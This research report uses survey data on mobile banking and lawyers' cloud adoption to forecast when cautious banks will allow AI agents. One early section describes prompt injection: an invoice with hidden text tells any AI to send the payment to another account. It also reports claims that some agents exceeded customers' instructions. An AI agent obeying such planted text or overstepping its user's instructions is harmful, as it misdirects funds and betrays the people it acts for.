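# How fast cautious users and institutions adopt convenient but riskier technologies, and what that implies for AI agents

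## What is being forecast and what counts as adoption

Technology adoption is the process by which people and organisations take up a new tool. Sociologists and economists have measured it for seeds, medicines, phones and software, including many tools that were convenient but exposed users to a new risk. Bank customers worried about accessing their accounts on a phone, and law firms worried about storing clients' files on another company's computers. Many of them eventually adopted these tools, and surveys recorded how quickly.

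AI agents now put banks, hospitals, law firms and governments in a similar position. An AI agent, or agentic assistant, is an AI system that takes actions in other software for a user or firm, as well as answering questions. It can log in to an account, fill in a form, send an email or pay a bill. When outside agents began accessing US bank customers' accounts, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks that hurried to contain the risk, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) for the news site Axios.

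A holdout is a person or institution that could use a technology but does not, for reasons that include security, privacy or confidentiality. This report forecasts how many of the institutions that now avoid AI agents for security reasons will use them, for what, and by when. The forecast must specify the use because an institution can be both a user and a holdout. For example, a bank may run its own agents in the back office for years while barring its customers' agents from making payments.

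### Convenience and risk

Mobile banking let customers check a balance or pay a bill from anywhere, but it also put access to the account on a device that people lose, lend and fill with other software. Cloud storage keeps files on a supplier's computers, so they survive a broken laptop and open on any device, but the supplier's staff or a thief with the password may also be able to reach them. With software as a service (SaaS), whole programs run on the supplier's computers and customers use them over the internet. A firm that rents its accounting program this way no longer maintains servers for it, but depends on the supplier to keep its data secret and the program running.

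A user who adopts an AI agent lets it act for them as well as see their data. The agent needs delegated access, which is permission to operate someone else's account. With a bank account, the crude way to grant this is to give the agent the customer's username and password. The agent can then do anything the customer can do, and the bank may see only an ordinary login. Alternatively, the bank can issue the agent a separate digital key, which it can limit to certain actions (such as reading transactions but not moving money), set to expire, and cancel without changing the customer's password.

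Banks are still deciding what kind of access to allow. JPMorgan limits some services that rely on shared passwords, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Axios had reported that some agents appeared to exceed their customers' instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify this. Two industry leaders told a banking conference that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer, according to Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026).

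Agents also bring a risk that older tools did not have in this form. In prompt injection, someone places text in a page, file or message, and an AI system wrongly follows it as an instruction. Language models are vulnerable because they receive the user's request and the material they read to carry it out as one stream of text, and they have no fully reliable way to tell a real instruction from text that looks like one.

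Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay the week's invoices, and one invoice contains an instruction for any AI system to send the money to a different account, written in white type on a white page so that the clerk doesn't see it. The agent may follow the instruction and send the payment with the clerk's full authority. The damage depends on what the agent can access. A tool that only summarises documents produces a bad summary, while one that can also send email may leak the files it has read. Developers train models to ignore such text, filter incoming documents and make the agent get a person's approval before it pays. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and frequent approvals use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

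### Forecasting from past cases

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished singular information, which concerns the particular case, from distributional or base-rate information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely far too heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. Forecasts of AI agents in banks naturally draw on singular information too, such as how good the software is, what the regulators want and who is running a trial.

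A base rate is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases, and those cases are the reference class. If 100 hospitals refused cloud storage one year and 20 of them were using it a year later, the base rate would be 20% a year and the 100 hospitals would be the reference class.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for large building projects, which he called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes how the forecaster picks a class of past projects large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. Flyvbjerg had reason to distrust the ordinary method, because rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than their planners forecast, and cost forecasts for transport projects had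 not improved in 70 years.

He illustrated the procedure with a story from Kahneman. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert's own team took eight years to finish.

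Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for combining base rates with the particulars of a case. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The editor believes that, shown two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. That converts to a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 on a scale from zero (chance) to one (perfect). The corrected forecast therefore moves only 60% of the way from the average to the editor's estimate, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. Nobody yet has a long enough run of scored predictions about AI agents to measure the equivalent fraction, which is an argument for staying fairly close to the class average.

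The same caution applies to the range around a forecast. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure of, the truth fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Kahneman and Tversky recommended starting from the spread of outcomes in the reference class and narrowing it only as far as past accuracy justifies. A forecaster whose predictions correlate 0.4 with outcomes can narrow the range by only about 8%, since √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.92.

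How well any of this carries over to a new technology is uncertain. Flyvbjerg conceded that the right reference class is harder to choose for "new and unfamiliar technologies", and that a method built on precedent may miss outcomes that lie outside every precedent. Kahneman and Tversky's partial solution was to change the quantity being compared. The costs of developing two unlike products are hardly comparable, but the percentages by which the two projects overran their budgets are. Similarly, the number of banks using AI agents has no precedent, but a forecaster can calculate the yearly conversion rate for phone banking, cloud software or farm seed. This rate is the share of remaining non-users who become users within a year, net of those who stop. The rates alone cannot show whether agents resemble those cases in the respects that determine the speed of adoption.

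### The S-shaped curve

*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the standard sociological text on the subject, describes the usual pattern of adoption. A few people adopt an innovation in each early period, then more and more do, and then the pace drops because few non-users remain. A plot of the running total looks like a stretched S. The logistic curve is the most common formula for it.

In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1960) described the adoption curve by its origin (when adoption begins), slope (how fast it proceeds) and ceiling (where it levels off). Hybrid corn yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary varieties. Griliches measured the origin as the year in which a district planted a tenth of its corn with hybrid seed. A slope of 1.00 meant that a district took four years to go from 12% to 88% adoption, and a slope of 0.5 meant eight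 years.

Griliches found that southern farmers looked slow to adopt hybrid corn because good hybrids suited to the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s, more than a decade after the Corn Belt had them. Until then, southern farmers were not holdouts in any useful sense, because they had little to refuse. Likewise, a bank is a holdout only once an agent that could do the job is on sale to it. Griliches also found that the ceiling on adoption differed by region. Nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt ended up under hybrid seed, while the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas levelled off at about 30 to 60%, because the seed was profitable only on their better or irrigated land. A forecaster who assumes that every holdout eventually converts will overestimate adoption wherever the ceiling is low. Griliches added that ceilings change, for instance when better hybrids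 arrive, and a safer agent could raise the ceiling for banks in the same way.

### Who, out of what total, how deeply and when

Claims about agents in banks are hard to check against any adoption curve because nobody has agreed what they mean. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating banks' claims of AI adoption sceptically, because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on the investment. Measures of mobile banking had a similar problem. *Mobile Banking* (Merry, 2018) compares three surveys. For 2015, a survey by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, put use at 38% of adults with a bank account, while one by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, put it at 32% of households with an account. Another Federal Reserve survey put it at 51% of adults with an account in 2017.

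Any such adoption figure depends on four choices, one of which is who the survey counts. The FDIC counts households, which should raise its figure, since one member's phone can make the whole household a user. Yet its figure was lower than the Federal Reserve's. Merry thinks this is probably because the FDIC interviews people by telephone and in person, while the Federal Reserve's respondents filled in an online form and may have been more comfortable with technology to begin with. In 2023 the FDIC got usable answers from 29,483 of the 60,107 eligible households it sampled, or 49%, and weighted them to make up for the rest. Surveys of companies can overstate use even more than surveys of households, since a bank with thousands of staff may count as a user after one department runs a trial.

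The population against which adoption is measured matters just as much. In 2015, 38% of adults with a bank account used mobile banking. Among those who also owned a mobile phone, the same survey found 43%, the figure that the trade publication Banking Exchange reported. James Dearing, who studies how innovations spread, argued at a 2020 research retreat that researchers need to know the number of potential adopters to tell how far something has spread (*Translating research into practice*). For holdouts, the right denominator is those who have not yet adopted, and it shrinks every year. If 60 of 100 banks already use an agent and 10 more begin, overall adoption rises by 10 percentage points, but a quarter of the 40 holdouts have converted.

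Depth of adoption is how much people entrust to a technology, ranging from any use at all, to use for sensitive work, to use as the main method. Rogers defined adoption as a decision to make "full use" of an innovation, but most surveys count much less use as adoption. The 2015 survey asked people whether they had used mobile banking and, separately, whether they had done each of several tasks by phone. Merry found a sizeable group, whom she called task-only users, who said no to the general question but yes to at least one task. Her figures, the 43% above, and the Federal Reserve's *Mobile Banking* data file, which holds the numbers behind her charts, together give a range of adoption rates from one survey in one year.

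| By phone, in the past 12 months | Share of US adults with a bank account and a mobile phone, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Did any listed task, or said yes to "mobile banking" | about 59% |
| Checked a balance or recent transactions | 49% |
| Said yes to "mobile banking" | 43% |
| Moved money between their own accounts | 28% |
| Paid a bill | 23% |
| Deposited a cheque with the phone's camera | 22% |
| Sent money to relatives or friends in the US | 8% |

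About 24% named the phone as one of their three most important ways of dealing with the bank, the closest measure of use as the main method. Estimates of the share who used mobile banking in 2015 therefore range from 8% to 59%, depending on the depth of use being measured. The gap remained in the 2017 survey, in which 51% of adults with an account said they had accessed it by phone, but 61% said they had used a phone to check a balance or a transaction.

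Part of the gap comes from wording, since many people probably do not think of a text alert as banking, and part of it looks like caution. Of the people who said yes to the general question, 71% thought personal information was very or somewhat safe in mobile banking. Among task-only users, 54% thought it unsafe and another 14% did not know, yet they still checked their balances by phone. Such people are not holdouts for checking a balance, but they often are for moving money. People also move to deeper uses over time. In FDIC focus groups, many users had started with a basic task such as checking a balance and moved on to transfers as their confidence grew. Griliches's farmers also adopted gradually, and almost none of them planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. A forecast about banks has to specify whether the agent drafts a letter or sends the money, and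 how closely a person supervises it. UK regulators now have a four-step scale for that supervision, running from decision support to broad autonomy.

The last choice is the date, including the period a question covers. A question about the past 12 months includes people who tried a service once in January and then gave it up, which Rogers called discontinuance. Published figures can also change. The estimates for 2013 to 2017 in the FDIC's 2023 report may differ from those it first published, because the Census Bureau has since filled in missing answers with those of similar households.

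Mixing sources across dates distorts estimates more than any of this. In the Federal Reserve's first survey, mobile banking use rose from 20% in 2011 to 38% in 2015. The share of non-users fell from 80% to 62%, a yearly conversion rate of about 6%. The FDIC's figures, 23% in 2013 and 32% in 2015, also give about 6%. But joining the FDIC's 32% for 2015 to the third survey's 51% for 2017 gives 15% a year, and starting from the Federal Reserve's 38% instead gives 11%. Adoption may have sped up in those two years, but the joined figures can't be used to tell, because they mix the change of survey with the change in behaviour.

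### Writing the question down

A forecast question that can be scored later fixes all four choices in advance, names the evidence that will settle the answer, and includes a rule for doubtful cases. A workable form is "How many of the [institutions of a stated kind] that did not [use the technology at a stated depth] on [start date], and gave security, privacy or confidentiality as a reason, will do so on [end date], according to [source], with [rule for doubtful cases]?"

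For banks and their customers' agents, the blanks might read as follows.

| Part of the question | Bank example |
|---|---|
| Who counts | A US bank, taken as a whole, for its personal checking accounts |
| Out of what total | Those of the 25 largest by domestic deposits that, on 31 December 2026, do not allow the use described in the next row and have cited security, privacy or confidentiality |
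| At what depth | The bank lets a customer's outside AI agent start a payment, through access that the bank has approved, without the customer confirming each payment |
| By what date | In force on 31 December 2028; a trial that ended earlier does not count |
| Settled by | The bank's published account terms, or a public statement by the bank |
| Doubtful cases | If the terms are silent, the bank counts as a non-user; a bank that merges or fails leaves the total |

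Most of the disagreement would be about the depth row. If the row left out the words about confirming each payment, a bank whose customers tap "approve" every time would count as a user, which would probably raise the count a good deal. Without the words "through access that the bank has approved", a bank might count as a user just because it failed to notice agents logging in with customers' passwords.

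A forecaster can estimate how many banks on the list will convert, with a range, or give each bank a probability of converting. Probabilities are easy to score. A 30% forecast gets a penalty of (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the bank converts and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not. The Brier score is the average penalty over the whole list, and lower is better.

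## Consumers: mobile banking and personal cloud storage

US mobile banking makes a good first case because three organisations have surveyed Americans about it repeatedly. The FDIC asks households every two years how they accessed their bank accounts in the past 12 months and which method they used most. The Federal Reserve began a yearly survey of adults in December 2011 and reported the first results in *Consumers and Mobile Financial Services* (2012). The most recent figures come from *Bank Customers Continue to Use Mobile Apps More Than Any Other Channel* (2025), part of a series of polls by the American Bankers Association, a trade body.

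The Federal Reserve hired the research firm GfK, which drew survey respondents from a web panel of more than 50,000 people in randomly sampled households (PYMNTS, 2014). According to the Atlanta Fed's *Mobile Financial Services Are Still Growing* (2016), 1,064 of the 2,510 adults in the 2015 survey had also taken part in 2013 and 2014, so researchers can follow those people over time.

| Survey design | FDIC | Federal Reserve | American Bankers Association |
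|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Households with a bank account | Adults with a bank account and a mobile phone | Adults |
| How | Telephone and in person | Online panel recruited by random sampling | Online poll, weighted to match the adult population |
| Recent sample | Almost 30,000 households (2023) | 2,510 adults (2015) | 4,403 adults, in two halves (2025) |
| What it measures | Any use, and main method | Any use | Method used most often |
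| Banking on a tablet | Counts as online banking | Does not count | Counts as mobile |

The record these surveys produced is below, in percent. A dash means there is no figure for that year.

| Year | Any use (FDIC) | Main method (FDIC) | Any use (Federal Reserve) | Apps used most (American Bankers Association) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | – | – | 22 | – |
| 2012 | – | – | 29 | – |
| 2013 | 23.2 | 5.5 | 33 | – |
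| 2014 | – | – | 39 | – |
| 2015 | 31.9 | 9.2 | 43 | – |
| 2017 | 40.4 | 15.1 | – | 26 |
| 2019 | 63.8 | 34.0 | – | – |
| 2021 | 71.7 | 43.5 | – | 44 |
| 2023 | 74.9 | 48.3 | – | – |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 55 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 54 |

The share of households using mobile banking as their main way to bank trailed the share using it at all by three to five years. About 32% of households with an account used mobile banking in 2015, and about the same share used it as their main method by 2019. Among households that used mobile banking, the share that relied on it most rose from less than a quarter in 2013 to nearly two-thirds in 2023. A forecast of when institutions will first try a tool will therefore be several years too early for when they will depend on it.

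The share of households using mobile banking at all grew fastest between 2017 and 2019, before the pandemic. It rose 23 percentage points, after rising about 9 in each of the previous two-year periods. The share relying mainly on online banking fell 14 points over the same two years, so many households probably switched from a computer to a phone. Still, such an abrupt jump in a steady series is a reason to check whether the survey questions also changed, and basing a yearly rate on those two surveys alone would be risky.

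Growth has since slowed. The share using mobile banking as their main method rose by 9.5 points from 2019 to 2021 and by 4.8 points from 2021 to 2023. American Bankers Association polls show a similar levelling off, with 55% in 2024 (*Record Number of Bank Customers Use Mobile Apps*) and 54% in October 2025, a difference too small to distinguish from sampling error.

The polls match the FDIC's figures closely in some years and poorly in others. For 2021, ABA Banking Journal's *Morning Consult* (2021) reported 44%, almost identical to the FDIC's 43.5%, but for 2017 the poll's figure was 26% and the FDIC's was 15.1%. Counting tablets as mobile raises the poll's figure, and so does polling only people who are online. A 2018 poll from the same series, reported by the bankers' association OBA (2018), found that 70% of Americans managed their bank account on a mobile device at least once a month.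 That is higher than the FDIC's figure a year later for households that had done so at least once in 12 months.

### Computers first, then smartphones

US banks began to offer online banking by computer in the mid-1990s, before mobile banking existed. By 2014, 74% of adults with a bank account had used online banking in the past year, against 35% for mobile banking, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumers and Mobile Financial Services* (2015). Many banks made customers enrol in online banking before they could enrol in mobile banking, and 95% of mobile banking users also banked online. Mobile banking was therefore a smaller step than it looks, because most early users had already accepted reaching their money over the internet.

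The share of households using online banking as their main banking method peaked at 37.7% in 2015 and fell to 19.8% by 2023. About two-thirds of households still used it at least once a year from 2019 to 2023. In 2023, 91.8% of households with an account used a cash machine or bank teller at least once, and just 2.0% used only mobile banking.

The spread of smartphones explains much of the early growth in mobile banking. Among smartphone owners with a bank account, use rose only from 51% in 2013 to 52% in 2014 and 53% in 2015. Over the same two years, smartphones rose from 61% to 77% of all mobile phones. That increase would add about (0.77 − 0.61) × 0.52 ≈ 0.08, or 8 of the 10 points by which overall use rose.

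The flat rate of mobile banking among smartphone owners may hide some non-users who took it up, since people who bought their first smartphone in 2015 were probably less keen on new technology than those who had one in 2013. But many of the Federal Reserve's 2011 non-users resembled Griliches's southern farmers, who had no good hybrid seed available to them. Their phones did the job badly, and many started using mobile banking when they got better ones.

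### The reasons non-users gave

In the 2011 survey, 58% of mobile phone owners who did not use mobile banking said their banking needs were already met, and 48% said they were concerned about security. About 22% did not trust the technology to process transactions properly, 18% cited the cost of data, and 17% cited the small screen. A year later, 54% said their needs were met (Telecoms Tech News, 2013).

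By 2015 the two leading reasons for not using mobile banking had become far more common. The Federal Reserve's *Consumers and Mobile Financial Services* (2016) reports that 88% of non-users said their needs were already met and 73% cited security. Much of the rise probably comes from a change in the question, not from non-users becoming more opposed. The early surveys asked for people's main reasons, according to the Federal Reserve staff slides *Consumers Use of Mobile Financial Services 2013*. Later surveys asked about each reason in turn, and people agree to more reasons when asked that way. Security was about five-sixths as common as "needs met" in both 2011 and 2015.

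Figures from the later surveys are easier to compare. The share of non-users with security concerns was 69% in 2013, 62% in 2014 and 73% in 2015. In 2014, 945 people answered, so the sampling error is about 3 points either way. The swings are therefore probably real, but they show no trend. Mobile banking use rose by 10 points over the same period.

When the Federal Reserve asked what worried people, the answers were fairly general. In 2011, 54% of those with security concerns chose hackers getting into their phone remotely, 19% chose a lost or stolen phone, and 18% chose interception of their data. In 2014, the most common answer was all of the listed risks, at 43%.

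If 88% of non-users said their needs were met and 73% cited security, at least 61% must have given both of these leading reasons. Most holdouts were therefore worried about security and also saw little to gain from mobile banking. It is hard to know which reason mattered more, but 59% of non-users in 2014 said they would have no interest in any mobile banking activity even if their concerns went away, which suggests that lack of need may have mattered more. Among the remaining non-users, the share who wanted to check balances by phone fell from 55% in 2011 to 32% in 2014. Banking Exchange had reported after the 2013 survey that non-users were becoming more sceptical of both the benefits and the security.

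In 2014, 35% of mobile banking users said they started mainly for convenience, 33% because they got a smartphone, and 20% because their bank began offering the service. At most 12% had any other main reason, including reassurance about security.

The Federal Reserve defined mobile payments broadly, to include purchases, bills and transfers to other people. By that definition, 12% of phone owners made one in 2011 and 24% did in 2015. Those who made none in 2011 most often cited security (42%), followed by seeing no benefit (37%) and finding other methods easier (36%). In 2015, 80% of nonusers said cash or cards were easier and 67% cited security. People were more likely to put security first when the phone could spend their money, which is closer than checking a balance to what an AI agent does with delegated access.

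### Whether fear kept people out

Users and non-users of mobile banking disagreed sharply about its safety. In 2015, according to the Federal Reserve, 71% of users thought it very or somewhat safe for personal information, against only 25% of non-users. *Barriers to Consumer Mobile Financial Services Adoption*, by David Lott, a payments specialist at the Atlanta Fed, noted that 28% of non-users thought it "very unsafe", against 3% of users. Lott concluded that the industry needed to do more to educate customers about security. That advice assumes that people will start using mobile banking once they believe it is safe.

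Using mobile banking could also make people see it as less risky. Someone who checks a balance by phone every week for a year without losing money has evidence of its safety that a non-user lacks. People may also adjust their beliefs to fit what they already do. A single survey would show the same gap between users and non-users whichever explanation is right.

Between 2011 and 2015, the share of users who thought mobile banking was safe went from 74% to 71%, and the share of non-users who thought so went from about 24% to 25%. Among non-users, uncertainty turned into distrust. The share who did not know how safe it was fell from 40% to 18%, while the share who thought it unsafe rose from 36% to about 57%.

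Meanwhile, the group of users had doubled. Between 2011 and 2015, users who thought mobile banking safe rose from about 16% to 31% of all phone owners, a gain of 15 points, while non-users who thought it safe fell by only 5 points, from about 19% to 14%. So most of the additional users who felt safe must have been people who were unsure or distrustful in 2011 and changed their minds, rather than non-users who already felt safe. The calculation is rough, because the 2011 figures cover all phone owners and the 2015 ones only those with a bank account, and the answer options changed slightly.

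It also doesn't show whether people changed their minds before or after they started using mobile banking. Two other findings suggest that many changed their minds afterward, or that belief mattered less than it seemed to. About 23% of users in 2015 thought mobile banking was unsafe and used it anyway. In the 2012 survey, use rose while people became more likely to call the technology "very unsafe" or to say they did not know, according to a passage from the Federal Reserve's report quoted in CRE's *The two factors limiting consumer adoption of mobile banking and payments*. If fear had been the main barrier, use should have fallen as fear grew.

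A proper test would record non-users' beliefs in one year and check who had become users by the next. The Federal Reserve did this for non-users' intentions, using people who answered in both 2013 and 2014.

| What non-users said in 2013 about the next 12 months | Share using mobile banking in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Definitely or probably will use it | 28% |
| Probably will not | 15% |
| Definitely will not | 2% |

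People's stated intentions helped predict who would start, but overstated how many would. Fewer than a third of those who expected to start did so, and those who said they "probably will not" started at more than half that rate. Only those who firmly refused reliably did as they said. Among those who expected to start, 42% of those who had a smartphone in 2014 had started, compared with 3% of those with a basic phone.

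Some repeat respondents also appeared to stop using mobile banking. About 11% of non-users in 2013 said they were users in 2014, but 14% of users in 2013 said in 2014 that they had not used mobile banking in the past year. Some of the second group may have been Merry's task-only users, who could easily answer yes one year and no the next without changing what they did. Total use among repeat respondents rose only from 33% to 35%, compared with a rise from 33% to 39% in the full survey, so anyone estimating a conversion rate should look at both.

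### Who held out longest

Older people were the slowest to adopt mobile banking. Among phone owners aged 60 and over with a bank account, 5% used it in 2011, 10% in 2012, 9% in 2013 and 13% in 2014. The figure reached 18% in 2015, when about 67% of millennials used it, according to FinTech Futures' *Old left cold by US mobile banking*. The FDIC's figures on households that use mobile banking as their main way to bank show the same pattern by householder's age over a longer period.

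| Age | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 24 | 19.7% | 24.1% | 35.3% | 62.9% | 74.1% | 76.6% |
| 25 to 34 | 12.8% | 21.5% | 34.1% | 61.7% | 69.4% | 74.8% |
| 35 to 44 | 8.6% | 13.9% | 22.0% | 49.8% | 60.5% | 66.4% |
| 45 to 54 | 3.6% | 7.3% | 12.8% | 36.3% | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| 55 to 64 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 21.3% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| 65 or older | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 8.3% | 15.3% | 19.3% |

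The oldest households in 2023 were about where the youngest had been in 2013. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups in 2023 was 57 points, compared with 22 points between households without a high school diploma and those with a college degree, and 11 points between metropolitan and other areas.

Some of the rise among older households happened because younger users grew older and kept their habits. But this can't explain most of it, because many people switched in middle age. Among householders aged 45 to 54 in 2013, 3.6% used mobile banking as their main method. By 2023, when roughly the same people were 55 to 64, 39.7% did.

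Many older households did not switch, though. Bank tellers remained the most common main way to bank for households aged 65 or older, at 30.4% in 2023, nearly the same as two years earlier. About 9% of these households used only tellers, compared with 1.5% of younger ones. The American Bankers Association found more change among baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964). The share who banked mostly by computer fell from 41% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and mobile apps, at 38%, overtook computers for the first time in that series. The association's online poll probably misses many people who rely on tellers, so the FDIC's lower figures are a better guide to how many people have not switched.

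Lack of a smartphone explains a shrinking share of the households that do not use mobile banking. Among households with a bank account, smartphone access rose from 60.6% in 2013 to 88.5% in 2023. Dividing the share that used mobile banking at all by the share with smartphone access gives about 38% in 2013, 74% in 2019 and 85% in 2023. So in 2023, more than a decade after the Federal Reserve's first survey, roughly one in seven households with smartphone access still did not use mobile banking.

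### Personal cloud storage

A breach of personal cloud storage can be harder to undo than mobile banking fraud, because a bank can often refund a fraudulent payment but nobody can take back a private document once strangers have copied it.

In a 2014 survey of individuals' internet use by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, about one in five people aged 16 to 74 had used online storage space to save files. That is roughly the share of US phone owners who used mobile banking in 2011. Because the cloud storage figure covers only one year, it doesn't show how quickly non-users became users, so mobile banking is much stronger consumer evidence on speed.

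Cloud storage is also harder to measure, because people can start using it without deciding to. Many phones offer to back up photographs during setup, and someone who accepts without much thought may later tell a survey that they don't use cloud storage. Similarly, some people checked their balance by phone but said they did not use mobile banking. A better survey question would ask about a specific act, such as storing a copy of a passport or a medical letter online, because someone who stores holiday photographs there may still avoid storing anything sensitive.

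## Law firms and ordinary businesses: cloud software

Lawyers had a stronger reason than most bank customers to keep their files off other people's computers. They have a professional duty to keep client information confidential, and the authorities that license them can discipline those who breach it. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national organisation of US lawyers, has surveyed its members about cloud software since at least 2010, which provides an unusually long record of a cautious profession's response to the technology.

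For the 2013 survey on office technology, a research firm emailed 12,500 ABA members in private practice and got 888 completed questionnaires, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers say they like storing data online* (2013). Only about 7% replied, and lawyers who like technology may have been more likely to reply. The 2024 survey had 512 respondents, according to LawNext's *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). With samples of these sizes, sampling error alone is 3 or 4 percentage points either way. Lawyers were asked in 2013 whether they had ever used web-based software, so the 2013 figure includes those who had stopped.

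The full report is expensive ($1,995 in 2016), so the public record is mostly summaries by journalists, bloggers and software sellers. The table combines figures from LawNext (2013), Black's *Law Firms and Cloud Computing in 2014* (2014), Idaho Business Review's *Significantly more lawyers are using cloud computing in 2017* (2017), MyCase's *ABA Survey Results*, Business of Tech's *Insightful data from the legal field on technology use* (2022) and Xira's *Legal Tech Adoption* (2025).

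| Year | All lawyers (% who had used the cloud) | Solo | Firms of 2–9 | Firms of 10–49 | Firms of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20 | – | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 16 | 23 | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 21 | 29 | – | – | – |
| 2013 | 31 | 40 | 36 | 30 | 19 |
| 2014 | 33 | 35 | 35 | 29 | 19 |
| 2015 | about 30 | 37 | 40 | 23 | 17 |
| 2016 | 38 | 42 | 46 | 33 | 20 |
| 2017 | 52 | 56 | 56 | 52 | 42 |
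| 2018 | 55 | 59 | 58 | 56 | 44 |
| 2019 | 58 | 59 | 61 | 60 | 51 |
| 2020 | 59 | 52 | 62 | 57 | 63 |
| 2021 | 60 | 52 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 70 | 84 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 75 | – | – | – | – |

Xira gives 42% for 2015, which is almost certainly wrong, since no firm size in the table was above 40% that year. LexisNexis' *Three tech trends small law firms should watch* puts the figure at just over 30%.

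The headline figures count "don't know" answers in the total. In 2018, 54.6% of lawyers said they used the cloud, 32.9% said they did not and 12.5% did not know, according to the ABA's summary in *TECHREPORT 2018*, reposted by Gutierrez (2019). Excluding the "don't know" answers raises the 2018 figure to about 62%. Dennis Kennedy, the lawyer who wrote the summary, thought many lawyers were using the cloud without realising it. Only 36.2% of those in firms of more than 500 said they used it, which Kennedy attributed to how little they knew about their own firms' systems. Confusion about the term was widespread. In a 2012 survey cited by Above the Law, a legal news site, 51% of Americans believed that stormy weather could interfere with cloud computing.

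### Sudden jumps in a small survey

Reported use stalled at about a third from 2013 to 2015, then rose 14 points between 2016 and 2017. Use rose at firms of every size, so a change in the mix of respondents can't explain the jump. The rise was largest, at 22 points, in firms of 100 or more lawyers, which rarely replace their systems that quickly. It was also larger than non-users had expected. LawNext reported that in 2016 only 7% of them expected to start within a year, which would have added about 4 points to overall use, and 42% said they never would.

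Some of the 14 points probably came from lawyers who realised that they were already using the cloud. Nicole Black, a lawyer at MyCase, which sells cloud software to law firms, had predicted in 2015 that self-reported use would rise for this reason. The share of respondents who named Microsoft's online office programs jumped from 7% in 2019 to 49% in 2020, while total cloud use rose by one point. The ABA probably changed the survey's wording or list of products, since lawyers could hardly have switched office software that fast.

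The pandemic had less effect on cloud use than people expected. Lawyers answered the 2020 survey between March and May, and MyCase argued that remote working had since sped up adoption by years. But the 2021 figure was only 60%, a result that Kennedy's summary that year, quoted by Christian in *TechReport 2021*, called "difficult to comprehend, let alone explain". Use reached 70% in 2022, but much of that rise came from solo lawyers, whose reported use went from 52% to 84% in a year. Solo lawyers made up 24% of respondents in 2021, according to Cicero Software's *Trends in Legal Technology in 2021*. If their share was similar in 2022, they account for almost 8 of the 10 points, and probably only one or two hundred of them answered the survey.

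In 2013, 40% of solo lawyers had used cloud software, about twice the share in firms of 100 or more lawyers. Black attributed the gap to large firms having already paid for their own servers and technical staff, so that renting software saved them less. Large firms overtook solo lawyers in 2020.

Some lawyers in large firms started using cloud services before their firms had officially decided on them. In 2014, 67% of cloud users in firms of 100 to 499 lawyers used Dropbox, a file storage service popular with consumers, and Black wondered whether their IT departments knew. A survey of individual lawyers can detect shadow use, meaning staff use of tools their employer has not approved, but a firm answering for itself may not know about it.

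### Worry and precaution

In 2016, 63% of lawyers who didn't use the cloud cited confidentiality or security, 54% disliked having less control of their data and 50% were unfamiliar with the technology. Only 24% said their existing software was good enough, whereas most people who avoided mobile banking said their needs were already met. The share of non-users citing confidentiality or security was about the same in 2018 (56%) as in 2013 (58%), while cloud use rose from 31% to 55%.

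Lawyers who used the cloud worried at least as much as those who didn't. Confidentiality and security concerned 72% of users in 2013 and 63% in 2018. Small differences between the two groups mean little, because users named their biggest concerns while non-users named what had stopped them. But many lawyers adopted the cloud while still worried about it, whereas most mobile banking users thought mobile banking was safe.

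Despite their worry, lawyers who used the cloud reported taking few precautions. The table shows the share who reported taking each of several measures on the ABA's list.

| Precaution (%) | 2013 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's privacy policy | 44 | 38 | 38 | 28 |
| Made regular local backups | 41 | 36 | 36 | 27 |
| Read the terms of service | 41 | 29 | 34 | 27 |
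| Used only services with encrypted connections | 40 | 36 | 34 | 35 |
| Read ethics rules or opinions on the cloud | – | 29 | 34 | 25 |
| Took none of the listed measures | – | 12 | 11 | 7 |

Nelson (2019), in *2019 ABA Legal Technology Survey*, noted that encryption, the most common of the 13 precautions, reached 35% of respondents, and that only 7% took none. 2Civility (2019), the site of an Illinois commission on lawyers' professionalism, misread the survey when it reported that only 35% of firms took standard precautions. Encryption is also a weak indicator of care, because by 2019 nearly every major web service encrypted its connections, so many of the other 65% were probably protected without knowing it.

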